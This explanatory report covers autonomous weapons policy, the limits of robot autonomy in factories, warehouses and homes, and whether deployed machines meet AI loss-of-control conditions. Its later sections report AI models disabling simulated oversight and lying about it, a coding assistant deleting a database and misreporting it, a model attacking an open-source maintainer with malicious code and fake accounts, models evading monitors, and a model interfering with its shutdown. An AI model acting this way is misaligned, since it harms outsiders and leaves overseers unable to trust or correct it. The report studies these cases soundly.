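Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in a statement on 26 February. He wrote that partly autonomous weapons were vital to defending democracies and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical later, but he said today's most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Earlier that day, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, had written that the department had no interest in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use the model for all lawful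 purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. He gave Anthropic until the next afternoon to agree. After the company refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

Both sides said they did not want to put Claude in charge of a fully autonomous weapon at that time. They disagreed about who should set the limit. "Any lawful use" would permit such a weapon if the military changed its mind, because neither the directive nor any general American law forbids one.

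The Pentagon can fairly argue that voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and that an army can't depend on a company that might withdraw its product during a war. Anthropic argues that the developer knows best where its model fails. Under the tracing condition, that knowledge is useful only if it reaches the people who will answer for the weapon. They can ignore a warning, but a contract can force them to take notice.

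The June memorandum settled the dispute over supplier limits in the government's favour, at least as policy. It requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, as Nguyen and Horowitz discuss, and it places accountability for the use of AI in the military chain of command. This moves institutional control from suppliers to the government rather than from people to machines, but it removes one of the parties that could have refused certain uses.

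### The arguments for and against a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that the law of war requires judgements that software can't make. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and hold back if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software may recognise a lorry by its shape, but how much harm is excessive depends on the purpose of the attack and can change while the drone is in the air. Many supporters add that it is wrong for a person to die because a sensor reading matched a pattern, however accurate the sensor. Gallego worries that taking people out of the decision makes it easier to kill and therefore to go to war.

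Opponents reply that the law already forbids commanders to launch any weapon, autonomous or not, that they can't direct at a lawful target. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could eventually comply with the law better than soldiers, because they don't shoot out of fear or revenge and needn't fire first to protect themselves. The United States argued at the UN talks in 2018 that greater autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate.

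The case for autonomy is convincing when the target is distinctive and no civilians are present, as with an incoming missile or a warship far from other traffic, but it is much weaker when the targets are people in a town.

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, as well as those designed or used to attack people. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal if their use was limited in target types, area, duration and scale, no civilians were present, and people could intervene. In August 2026, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain.

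This division suits the evidence better than a total ban or reliance on existing law alone, because it restricts the two-hour search of a town without outlawing ship defences. Compliance would be hard to verify, though, because a drone that waits for its operator may look the same as one that doesn't, and a software update could remove the wait. Inspectors can count landmines, but they would struggle to check the code on every drone an army flies.

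### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In recent years an expert group has worked on a draft that, like the ICRC's proposal, would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armies may use others. The group adopted a heavily weakened report in September 2026.

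Two months later, the convention's review conference had to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States and Russia resisted, having long maintained that existing law is enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed.

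| Stage | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon, 20 November | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2 am on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
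| Adopted on Saturday morning | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both terms were gone by 3:30 am. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

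States can still make the future instrument a binding protocol, but only if every member agrees. Until then, existing law applies, and each army decides how much human judgement is appropriate.

Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate one outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. Such agreements can still put pressure on countries that stay out by making a weapon disreputable and harder to buy. But they are least likely to hold where people fear an invasion. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the landmine treaty.

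## How much do robots in factories, warehouses and homes do without people?

Most autonomous machines work indoors, in places that their owners have arranged around them. A factory arm, for example, is bolted to the floor behind a fence that keeps people away from it. Engineers gave up direct control of such arms as early as 1961, when General Motors put the first industrial robot, Unimate, to work in Newjersey. It repeated its programmed motions without an operator. Any claim that people are now losing control of robots has to take into account that some robots were already working this way in 1961.

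People control different kinds of robot in very different ways:

| Robot | Who chooses the action? | Who can stop it? | What limits where it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | An engineer, in a program written beforehand | Anyone who presses the emergency stop or opens the gate | Its fixed base, and usually a fence |
| Warehouse fleet | Central software, which assigns jobs and routes | Staff on the floor or in a control room | A mapped floor, much of it closed to people |
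| Surgical robot | The surgeon, moment by moment | The surgeon and the theatre team | The reach of the instruments inside the patient |
| Humanoid with a learned model | The model, or a person driving it remotely | People nearby or the remote driver, though it may fall | A marked-off area at work, but only the walls at home |

### Arms, fleets and surgical instruments

Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, more than double the total seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59 per cent of them in China. A typical arm welds or lifts along a path an engineer has programmed. The arm does nearly the whole task without people, but its owner can check what it will do by running the program and watching.

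Amazon has the best-known warehouse fleet. It deployed its millionth robot in 2025, when it employed about 1.2 million people in its warehouses, GeekWire reported. Many of these robots are low platforms that drive under a set of shelves and carry it to a worker. Central software chooses which shelves to fetch and which platform to send. An AI system called DeepFleet manages the traffic, which Amazon says makes journeys 10 per cent faster. The platforms mostly drive where people don't walk. A technician who enters their area wears a vest whose signal makes nearby robots slow down and avoid the technician. Proteus, which The Robot Report calls Amazon's first true autonomous mobile robot, drives among workers and uses its sensors to avoid them.

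The same software also directs workers at picking stations, determining which item they handle next and how soon the following one arrives. Warehouse workers may therefore have lost more control over their own pace than over the robots.

Makers sold 8,400 surgical robots in 2025, up 57 per cent on the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Surgeons can keep direct control even as hospitals buy more of these robots. With the widely used da Vinci system, a surgeon sits at a console and moves two hand controllers, and the instruments inside the patient copy the movements on a smaller scale and without hand tremor. If the surgeon's head leaves the viewer, the instruments stop following.

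Surgical robots may come to need less human control. In 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University researchers reported that a robot trained on recordings of surgery had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight gallbladders without a surgeon's help. The organs came from dead pigs, so the robot didn't have to deal with bleeding or the movement caused by breathing.

### How many humanoids have a job?

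The federation counts about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025 for commercial and professional use, or one for every 86 industrial robots that factories installed. Its figures for service robots come from a sample of 238 suppliers, so the true number may be higher. Alex Zhou, whose company LinkerBot makes robot hands, estimates that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids of all kinds last year, but that only the low thousands are working and most of the others went into entertainment. His estimate appears in Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investors' newsletter that compares the industry's announcements with what customers confirm.

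Agility Robotics, an American company that makes a two-legged robot called Digit, has one of the longest commercial records. The company says that Digit has worked for more than 65,000 hours and that nine customer facilities have committed to it, according to Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*. The numbers at each site are small. The logistics company GXO has three Digits at its warehouse in Georgia, where they have moved over 100,000 plastic totes since 2024. Agility's slides list eight at the parts maker Schaeffler, but Schaeffler says it has three. In the first half of 2026, Agility sold no robots and took in $174,362.

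The orders are far larger. One customer with ties to Agility has conditionally ordered 1,000 robots, and GXO has signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 from Agility's rival Apptronik. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Tesla has begun making its first production-quality Optimus humanoids in California, but in January Elon Musk told investors that Tesla's own factories were not yet using Optimus in any material way. HSBC analyst Helen Fang expects makers in China to ship three times as many humanoids in 2026 as in 2025. She expects about half of demand to come from factories and a fifth from exhibitions and demonstrations.

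### What the success rates leave out

Agility reports about 98 per cent accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. If a robot moved 60 totes an hour and failed with 2 per cent of them, somebody would have to deal with about ten failures in an eight-hour shift, unless the robot recovered by itself. A worker responsible for ten such robots would face a new problem every five minutes on average.

Longer jobs are even harder because each step adds a chance of error. If a home robot handles each dish correctly 98 per cent of the time, its chance of loading 20 dishes without a mistake is 67 per cent (0.98^20).

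Nexithon Technologies found that no company publishes the share of tasks that need a person. Robotaxi companies withhold the same kind of number. Figure, an American maker of humanoid robots, came closer than most in November 2025, when it described its robots' work at a BMW plant in South Carolina. It said they had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Figure said its target was zero human interventions per shift, but it did not say how often people had stepped in.

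In the best published result, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks without an error in an eight-hour trial in China. Its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 760, at 95 per cent confidence. The robot was also repeating a single factory job, which is very different from tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Who is moving the humanoid?

A humanoid robot that folds a shirt may be running a learned model, replaying a recorded motion or copying a person in a virtual-reality headset. These can look the same to an observer. The International Federation of Robotics says most current uses of humanoids are specialised and "often require human teleoperation", meaning remote control.

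1X, a Norwegian-American company that sells a $20,000 home humanoid called NEO, is the most open about the human help its robot gets. On its *NEO* product page, 1X promises that the robot "works autonomously by default" and that owners can book a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it hasn't learned. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, these experts wear headsets and drive the robot at times the owner has chosen. Owners can also pilot NEO themselves with an app and a headset.

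It is much less clear how much NEO does on its own by default. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it in 2025, a person controlled its every action, according to TBPN Digest (2025). In February 2026, *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) still described a robot that needs help. In July, 1X showed NEO's new hands picking grapes and changing a light bulb. *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* (钟, 2026) cites a Wired interview that revealed that engineers had programmed some of the movements beforehand or were steering them live. OODA Loop noted that 1X had not specified which functions would be fully autonomous. Oitzman reported that the first NEOs off the production line went to the company's own research and home testing.

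Tesla has disclosed less about how much people control its Optimus robots. At a launch event in October 2024, the robots served drinks and chatted with guests, and one told a guest that a human was assisting it. In a video from Miami in December 2025, an Optimus raised both hands to its head, as if taking off a headset, and fell over backwards. Many viewers concluded that a remote operator had just taken off a headset. This is plausible, but Tesla has not confirmed it.

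*Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), by the small website Token Runner, checked ten of the makers' own videos in October. Three, all from Figure, stated that the robot was acting autonomously. One from the Chinese company AGIBOT had a partial label, five from Unitree, UBTECH and Boston Dynamics had none, and one from 1X had no captions to check. A missing label doesn't prove that someone was controlling the robot, and a label is only the maker's claim. Still, a company whose robot did everything by itself would have good reason to say so.

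Humanoids are often under more direct human control than their advertising implies, and the person controlling them may be a company employee the owner has never met. An article in The Robot Report argued that 1X should present NEO as a way for people to do housework remotely, provided it is open about when somebody is controlling the robot. According to 1X, owners must agree to every session and can end it at any time, and lights on the robot's head change colour while a remote operator is connected. These measures let owners intervene, as long as they are at home.

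The robots that do work by themselves at home are much simpler. People bought about 34 million consumer robots in 2025, mostly basic household machines such as vacuum cleaners. A robot vacuum can run all day without supervision largely because it is too small and weak to do much harm.

### From pictures and words to movements

The learned models that control humanoid robots are closely related to the language models behind chatbots. Engineers call them vision-language-action models because they take in images and words and output movements. RT-2, published by Google DeepMind in 2023, is an early example with a simple design.

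When someone asks the robot to put a cup in the sink, a camera takes a picture, and the model converts the picture and the request into lists of numbers. From these it calculates eight numbers for the next small movement: three for how far to shift the hand, three for how to turn it, one for how wide to open the gripper and one for whether the task is finished. Each movement number can take 256 values. If the hand could shift up to 10 centimetres either way in one step, the available positions would be less than a millimetre apart. An ordinary controller turns the numbers into motor commands, the arm moves, and the cycle repeats with a new picture.

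The largest version of RT-2 issued commands one to three times a second, which is too slow to catch a slipping glass. Figure's Helix, from 2025, therefore uses a large model to interpret the scene and the request seven to nine times a second, and a much smaller one to adjust the arms, hands and upper body 200 times a second.

Instead of programming each movement, engineers train the model on recordings of people doing the task, often by driving the robot remotely. They adjust the model's internal numbers until its output resembles what the people did. Figure used about 500 hours of such recordings to train Helix. Remote driving also produces training data, which is one reason 1X wants its experts to remotely drive the robots in people's homes.

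An engineer can read a conventional robot program line by line and simulate the arm's path before it moves. A learned model consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "keep away from the child". Its output depends on everything in the camera image, so a new tablecloth or low sunlight could change how the robot moves. Tests in a few hundred kitchens give some evidence of how it will behave in the next one, but far less than a single run of a fixed program gives about the next run.

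Mistakes can also build on each other. If the hand drifts slightly off course, the camera shows a scene unlike those in the training recordings, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong and the hand drifts further. If a task takes 200 steps and each step has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong, a robot that corrects every error immediately makes 0.2 bad steps per task on average, while one that never recovers from its first error makes about 19. In 2010 the computer scientists Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed that, for this reason, the errors of a machine that learns by imitation can grow with the square of the task's length.

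Models have improved quickly. RT-2 succeeded in 62 per cent of trials with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds or surroundings, compared with 32 per cent for its predecessor. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported that its model had kept a pair of robot arms making espresso for 13 hours. 1X says that its newer model lets NEO carry out actions "across countless scenarios", but this claim is about variety, not how often the actions succeed.

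### Fences, buttons and force limits

Because no one can inspect every movement beforehand, safety engineers rely on devices that work regardless of what the robot's main software does. The simplest is a fence with a gate that cuts the power when it opens. Another is the emergency stop, a red button on a separate circuit. It can stop the robot without relying on an AI model to follow a request to stop, which some models have resisted in tests.

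Robots that share space with people need other protection. In one method, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot stops if that person gets too close. If a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres a second and the arm takes half a second to detect this and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm also moves 0.3 metres before it stops, the sensors must react at a distance of at least 1.1 metres, plus a margin for error. The other method limits the robot's force so that contact is harmless. International guidance limits the force of pressing against a person to 65 newtons on the face, about the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object, and 140 newtons on the chest.

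In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first major revision since 2011 of ISO 10218, its safety standard for industrial robots. The standard has two parts, one for the robot and one for the whole installation. The revision specifies more precisely how reliable each safety function must be, incorporates earlier guidance on robots sharing space with people, and requires protection against cyberattacks that could make a robot unsafe. It also now applies the word "collaborative" to how a robot is used rather than to the robot itself, which is sensible because an otherwise safe arm becomes dangerous when it holds a knife.

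These limits restrict how much damage an unpredictable movement can do, though they don't make a learned model more predictable. They work well for a fixed arm.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

When an industrial arm loses power, its brakes hold it in place. A two-legged robot can fall if its power is cut, because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance with its motors.

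A person-sized humanoid that is leaning by 3 degrees when its motors go limp will be leaning by about 30 degrees a second later. Unitree's H2 weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.8 metres tall. If it toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor, or a person in the way, at about 7 metres a second (16 mph). NEO weighs only 30 kilograms and has a soft covering, and its fall from standing would release well under half as much energy but would still endanger a toddler underneath.

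Engineers distinguish between cutting a machine's power at once, bringing it to rest before cutting power, and bringing it to rest with the power left on. A humanoid robot can collapse if its power is cut at once. In the second kind of stop it might kneel or sit down first, and in the third it stands still and keeps balancing. Both are safer than collapsing, but both depend on the balancing software, which may be what has failed. Robotaxi designers face a similar problem, since a car that stops at once may stop in the fast lane.

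ISO 10218 is based on the assumption that machines remain stable without power. An ISO group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance, whether on legs or wheels. The group has to decide what counts as a safe stop and how far away people must be in case the robot falls. A study group at the engineering association IEEE concluded in 2025 that humanoids need new ways to measure and test stability. That year Agility still relied on the older practice of keeping people out of the area where its robot Digit was working, which gives up much of the advantage of a robot shaped to work alongside them.

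### Who gets hurt?

Robots rarely kill people at work. Larry Layne, a researcher at the US government's institute for occupational safety, found 41 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2017, fewer than two a year. In 78 per cent of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Many happened during maintenance, when workers have to go inside the fences that otherwise protect them.

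In warehouses, the pace of work may do more harm than collisions with robots. Fortune (2025) reports that Amazon puts safety "front and center" in its case for robots while defending itself against accusations about its safety record. Amazon said that in 2022 its sites with robots had 15 per cent fewer recordable injuries per hour worked than those without. Reveal, an investigative news outlet, found that from 2016 to 2019 serious injuries were more than 50 per cent more common at the sites with robots.

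A study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran helps explain why both sides can find support in the data. They estimated that robots at Amazon's warehouses reduced severe injuries by about 40 per cent but increased less severe ones by 77 per cent. The robots spare workers long walks and heavy loads, but they also bring items faster, so workers repeat the same reach and twist more often. Managers could reduce that repetition by changing the targets they set, but an emergency stop does not address it.

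A review of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 counted 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and more than 8,000 equipment malfunctions in robotic surgery. The reports often don't establish whether the robot, the surgeon or the patient's illness caused a death or injury.

Humanoid robots have worked too little for anyone to calculate an injury rate. Agility's have worked 65,000 hours, about as many as 32 full-time employees work in a year. A former head of product safety at Figure alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that the company had fired him for raising such concerns. Figure denied this and said it had fired him for poor performance.

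### When an outsider takes the controls

Hackers can also take control of a robot through its internet or Bluetooth connection. In 2024, strangers took over Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities, drove them around people's homes and shouted insults through the speakers. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including a humanoid, that let someone nearby take complete control. A compromised robot could then spread the attack to others within range. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems.

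Cases like these are poor evidence that machines are escaping human control in general, because another person takes control from the owner. The owner still loses control, though, and a 70-kilogram humanoid controlled by a stranger is far more dangerous than a vacuum cleaner.

Makers can also have access to the robots they sell. Agility Robotics warned a US Senate committee about a low-priced humanoid that continuously sends operating data to a remote server. Agility competes with Chinese companies and was asking for government support, so it stood to gain from the warning. But any maker that offers remote help or software updates, including American ones, needs a similar connection.

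The cybersecurity rules in ISO 10218 apply to industrial robots, not home robots. From December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products, including home robots, to build in security protections and fix known flaws. Until then, if someone else takes control of a home robot, its owner can switch it off, but only if they are in the room and the robot wouldn't fall on anyone.

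## Do deployed machines behave as loss-of-control scenarios describe?

The strangers who drove robot vacuums around American homes took control from the owners, but the vacuums did not resist anyone's control. AI safety researchers worry about a different case, in which an AI system works against the people who oversee it. A machine's record of crashes or wrong targets is poor evidence of whether it would work against its overseers, so that scenario has to be tested separately.

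### What the scenario requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, applies the term "loss of control" only where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework for responding to such events on the difference between these two cases. That distinction makes sense, because an emergency plan is useful only while people can still regain control.

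According to the International report, loss of control requires three things. The AI system must be able to undermine control, which includes planning over long periods, hiding what it does and evading people who try to stop it. It must also tend to use that ability. And people must have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do damage, for example in a power grid or with an account on a cloud computing service.

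A system could try to escape control because a person told it to. A more common worry is *misalignment*, in which a system's goals conflict with what people intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system that had learned the wrong goal might hide this or resist shutdown, since a correction would stop it from reaching that goal.

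The fourth condition, which comes from the definition, is that people have no reliable way to regain control. If they have one, the other three conditions lead only to an incident that people can end. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, make this condition central to their own definition. They also list seven warning signs: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a wrongly learned goal, and gradual drift in behaviour.

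How well the scenario fits taxis and drones depends on how loss of control is defined, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear, shared definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Taken out of context, those words would cover a drone without a radio or an artillery shell, because nobody can direct, modify or shut down either one after launch. The four conditions are stricter, and they distinguish a machine that nobody can reach from one that works against its overseers.

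### Three kinds of machine, four conditions

The table applies the conditions to machines people already use. It covers only scenarios in which an AI system actively undermines human control, not those in which people gradually stop exercising it.

| Condition | Robotaxis | Armed drones | Commercial robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to plan around people | No: the software predicts how people nearby will move, but not how its owners might try to stop it. | No: the software follows a marked target or looks for kinds of object it has learned to recognise. | Mostly no: factory and warehouse software plans only jobs and routes, though a general-purpose model directing a robot may plan more widely. |
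| Tendency to act against instructions | No good evidence: misread scenes, badly ordered rules and human mistakes are enough to explain the known violations. | No good evidence: recognition errors and the decisions of the people who launch the drones can explain the known cases. | Very little: robots drop things and fall over, and the main exception is a laboratory test on a robot dog. |
| Access to the means | Partly: a car can kill, but driving software has no evident way to copy itself or widen its own permissions. | Partly: a drone carries explosives, but it usually has one flight in which to use them. | Limited: most industrial robots stay behind a fence or on a mapped floor, though many home robots are connected to the internet. |
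| No reliable way to regain control | No: companies and regulators have taken whole fleets off the road within hours or days. | Only during a flight: nobody can recall a drone without a radio, but commanders can stop launching more. | No: people nearby can usually cut the power, although a humanoid may fall when they do. |

Drones come closest to meeting the fourth condition, but the loss of control over any one drone is short. A drone with a range of 60 kilometres that flies at 100 km/h comes down within 36 minutes, whether or not it finds a target. It can still kill people in that time, but it can't prevent its makers from changing the drones they build next.

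A few of IST's warning signs loosely fit ordinary machines. The software release that caused Waymo's cars to pass school buses resembles drift, and a recognition program that works in training but fails in smoke is somewhat like the agent that ignored the coin. None of the robotaxi or drone incidents described so far is good evidence of deception, manipulation or self-preservation by the software.

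IST also proposes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5, which could mislead anyone who applied it to these machines. Level 3 requires "multiple production incidents showing consistent patterns". Waymo's repeated failures to stop for school buses fit that description well, but nothing suggests that the cars were evading anyone. The scale works only if someone checks that each incident involves one of the warning signs before counting it.

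### Why acting alone takes so little planning

Planning ability is the range of steps a system can find and combine to reach a result. A machine can be highly autonomous with little of this ability. A landmine, for example, can't plan at all.

Robotaxi software works in a short, repeating cycle. It estimates where other road users are, predicts where they will be over the next few seconds, compares possible paths for the car and picks the one that scores best for safety, legality and progress. This is planning that takes people into account, but the software can choose only among paths for the car. It can't choose to copy its own code to another computer or give investigators a false account of a crash. It also has no way to represent an engineer who is about to suspend the service.

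A chess program is limited in the same way. It can work out an opponent's replies many moves ahead and beat any human player, but it can't act outside the game, and making it better at chess doesn't change that. Similarly, better driving would not by itself turn a robotaxi into a system that plans against its owners. Even if the driving software were built on a large language model, the limit would hold as long as the model could output only a path for the car.

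Targeting software is narrower still, because it only tracks a marked object or labels what the camera sees.

Neither kind of software needs to plan broadly to kill. How deadly a machine is depends mostly on what it carries, how fast it moves and who is nearby. In the earlier example, a small error rate and two hours over a town were enough to make a wrongful attack by the drone almost certain. A more capable planner might cause fewer deaths if it could recognise that the situation had changed and the attack no longer made sense.

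General-purpose models, by contrast, can write code, send messages and work through a problem in many steps, but most of them do not operate a physical machine. The evidence for the first two conditions therefore comes mainly from software that does not control vehicles or weapons.

### What general-purpose models have done

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and made false statements about it when confronted. Researchers had given the models a goal to achieve "at all costs". That instruction encourages extreme behaviour, so the tests are better evidence of what models can do than of what they tend to do.

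In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a live database during ordinary work, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that it then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its user that nobody could restore the data. They interpret this as deception with a rudimentary logic of self-preservation. The assistant certainly acted against its instructions, but this interpretation is less certain, because language models also produce false records and statements by mistake.

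The most serious evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026 it measured how well several models could hack into a practice network. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

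In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer noticed the code was malicious and rejected it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that the episode caused no real-world harm. The conditions were unusually permissive, since the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards that normally restrict hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5.

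Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated. If it had good grounds for that, the incident would look more like a misunderstanding than a disregard for limits. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by recreating the situation in simulation and concluded that the grounds were poor. For example, the model often took evidence that the maintainer used AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. It kept attacking even in replays where it said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person. In three of 25 replays, it attacked although its own notes included an explicit order not to.

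All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found pointed towards the conclusion that let the model carry on. They call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to complete the assigned task, though they describe their evidence for this as indirect.

More than one model behaved this way. Järviniemi and colleagues also put eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, while the other six models did so in 8 per cent or fewer. Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often treated the scenario as a possible test of their alignment. The researchers therefore could not establish whether the models had improved or had only become better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is uncertain for a related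 reason, since in most runs its output described the results it received as fabricated.

The July incident came closer to the loss-of-control scenario than anything robotaxis or drones are known to have done. The model planned around a person, exceeded the limits of its task and could reach outsiders. But people could still stop it. Its purpose also appears to differ from the one in the full scenario, because it attacked a stranger to finish its work, not to escape from AISI.

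Anthropic has disclosed four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to it. They therefore had better reason than Mythos 5 did in July to treat their targets as simulated. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This suggests such behaviour is rare, although Claude itself did the second stage of the review.

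In February, the International report judged that AI agents could not yet work alone for as long as a loss of control would require. It also said that the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the length would grow about 2.7 times in ten months, so the judgement may already be out of date. These incidents still fit the report's broader point that a system would have to combine many abilities reliably and over a long time in the real world.

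### Models are getting harder to monitor

People can stop a model in time only if they notice what it is doing. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the first. The second model reads the first one's actions and written reasoning, and can block a dangerous step.

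In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and they have become better at controlling what that reasoning shows when asked to. In tests where researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions. Other monitoring methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning. The full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties were weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

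Visible reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a separate incident inside the company, because the model's invalid arguments would have made its actions look justified.

People's ability to intervene is therefore at risk in both fields, though for different reasons. The driver of a partly automated car can see the road but may stop paying attention to it, while someone overseeing a general-purpose model may have too little information even when paying full attention.

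### Are the two lines meeting?

So far, the software with the broadest planning ability has mostly not controlled the machines with the most physical power. That would change if developers put general-purpose models in charge of those machines, as they have begun to do with some robots.

Whether a robot's model could behave as these scenarios describe depends largely on what it can do besides move the robot. Models such as RT-2 and Figure's Helix output only movements, so, like driving software, they have no evident way to edit a file or contact anyone. An AI agent that uses a robot as one of several tools may also be able to write and run code, and to change the code meant to stop it.

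Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, found that a language model directing a robot dog sometimes interfered with its own shutdown after a person pressed a button. This was a small, staged test in which the model could change the shutdown program. Factory robots avoid that weakness by having a separate emergency-stop circuit, but this separation is harder to achieve on a humanoid that needs software to stop safely.

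A general-purpose model could misuse a machine without running on it. Robotaxis and many robots receive software over a network, and researchers have shown that an outsider could take over several of Unitree's robots. Mythos 5 tried to covertly insert malicious code into a project that other people's software might depend on. The same kind of attack could in principle reach a fleet whose maker used that project. No model is known to have done this to vehicles or robots on its own initiative. A machine's exposure to such attacks would depend more on its security than on its autonomy.

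Armed drones will probably be slower to get such models, because GovAI expects that today's best capabilities won't fit on most of them for at least one to three years. Before then, a military could use a model on the ground to plan missions for many drones. Each drone would still have only simple recognition software, but the whole system would meet more of the conditions than any entry in the table. The model's permissions would then matter most, especially whether it could launch drones or only propose a mission to an officer.

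The two lines have therefore been combined in laboratories and a few products, but there is no good evidence yet that any deployed vehicle, weapon or robot has worked against its overseers.

### Does the comparison set the bar too high?

One could fairly object that these conditions are too strict. An autonomous weapon can kill civilians without scheming, deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. The drone that killed three people at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had software that lacked broad planning ability. If governments treated loss of control as the test of whether a machine is dangerous, they could dismiss machines that are already killing people.

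The objection is right about severity. A drone strike that kills three people is worse than a malicious code change that a maintainer rejects, even though the code change is much closer to the loss-of-control scenario. The conditions don't measure how severe a harm is, so an army can't use them to show that its weapons are acceptable.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause to find where people can intervene. It puts autonomous weapons under misuse, where people deploy AI to do harm, and scheming under misalignment, where a system pursues something its makers did not intend. It treats accidents as making every other risk worse.

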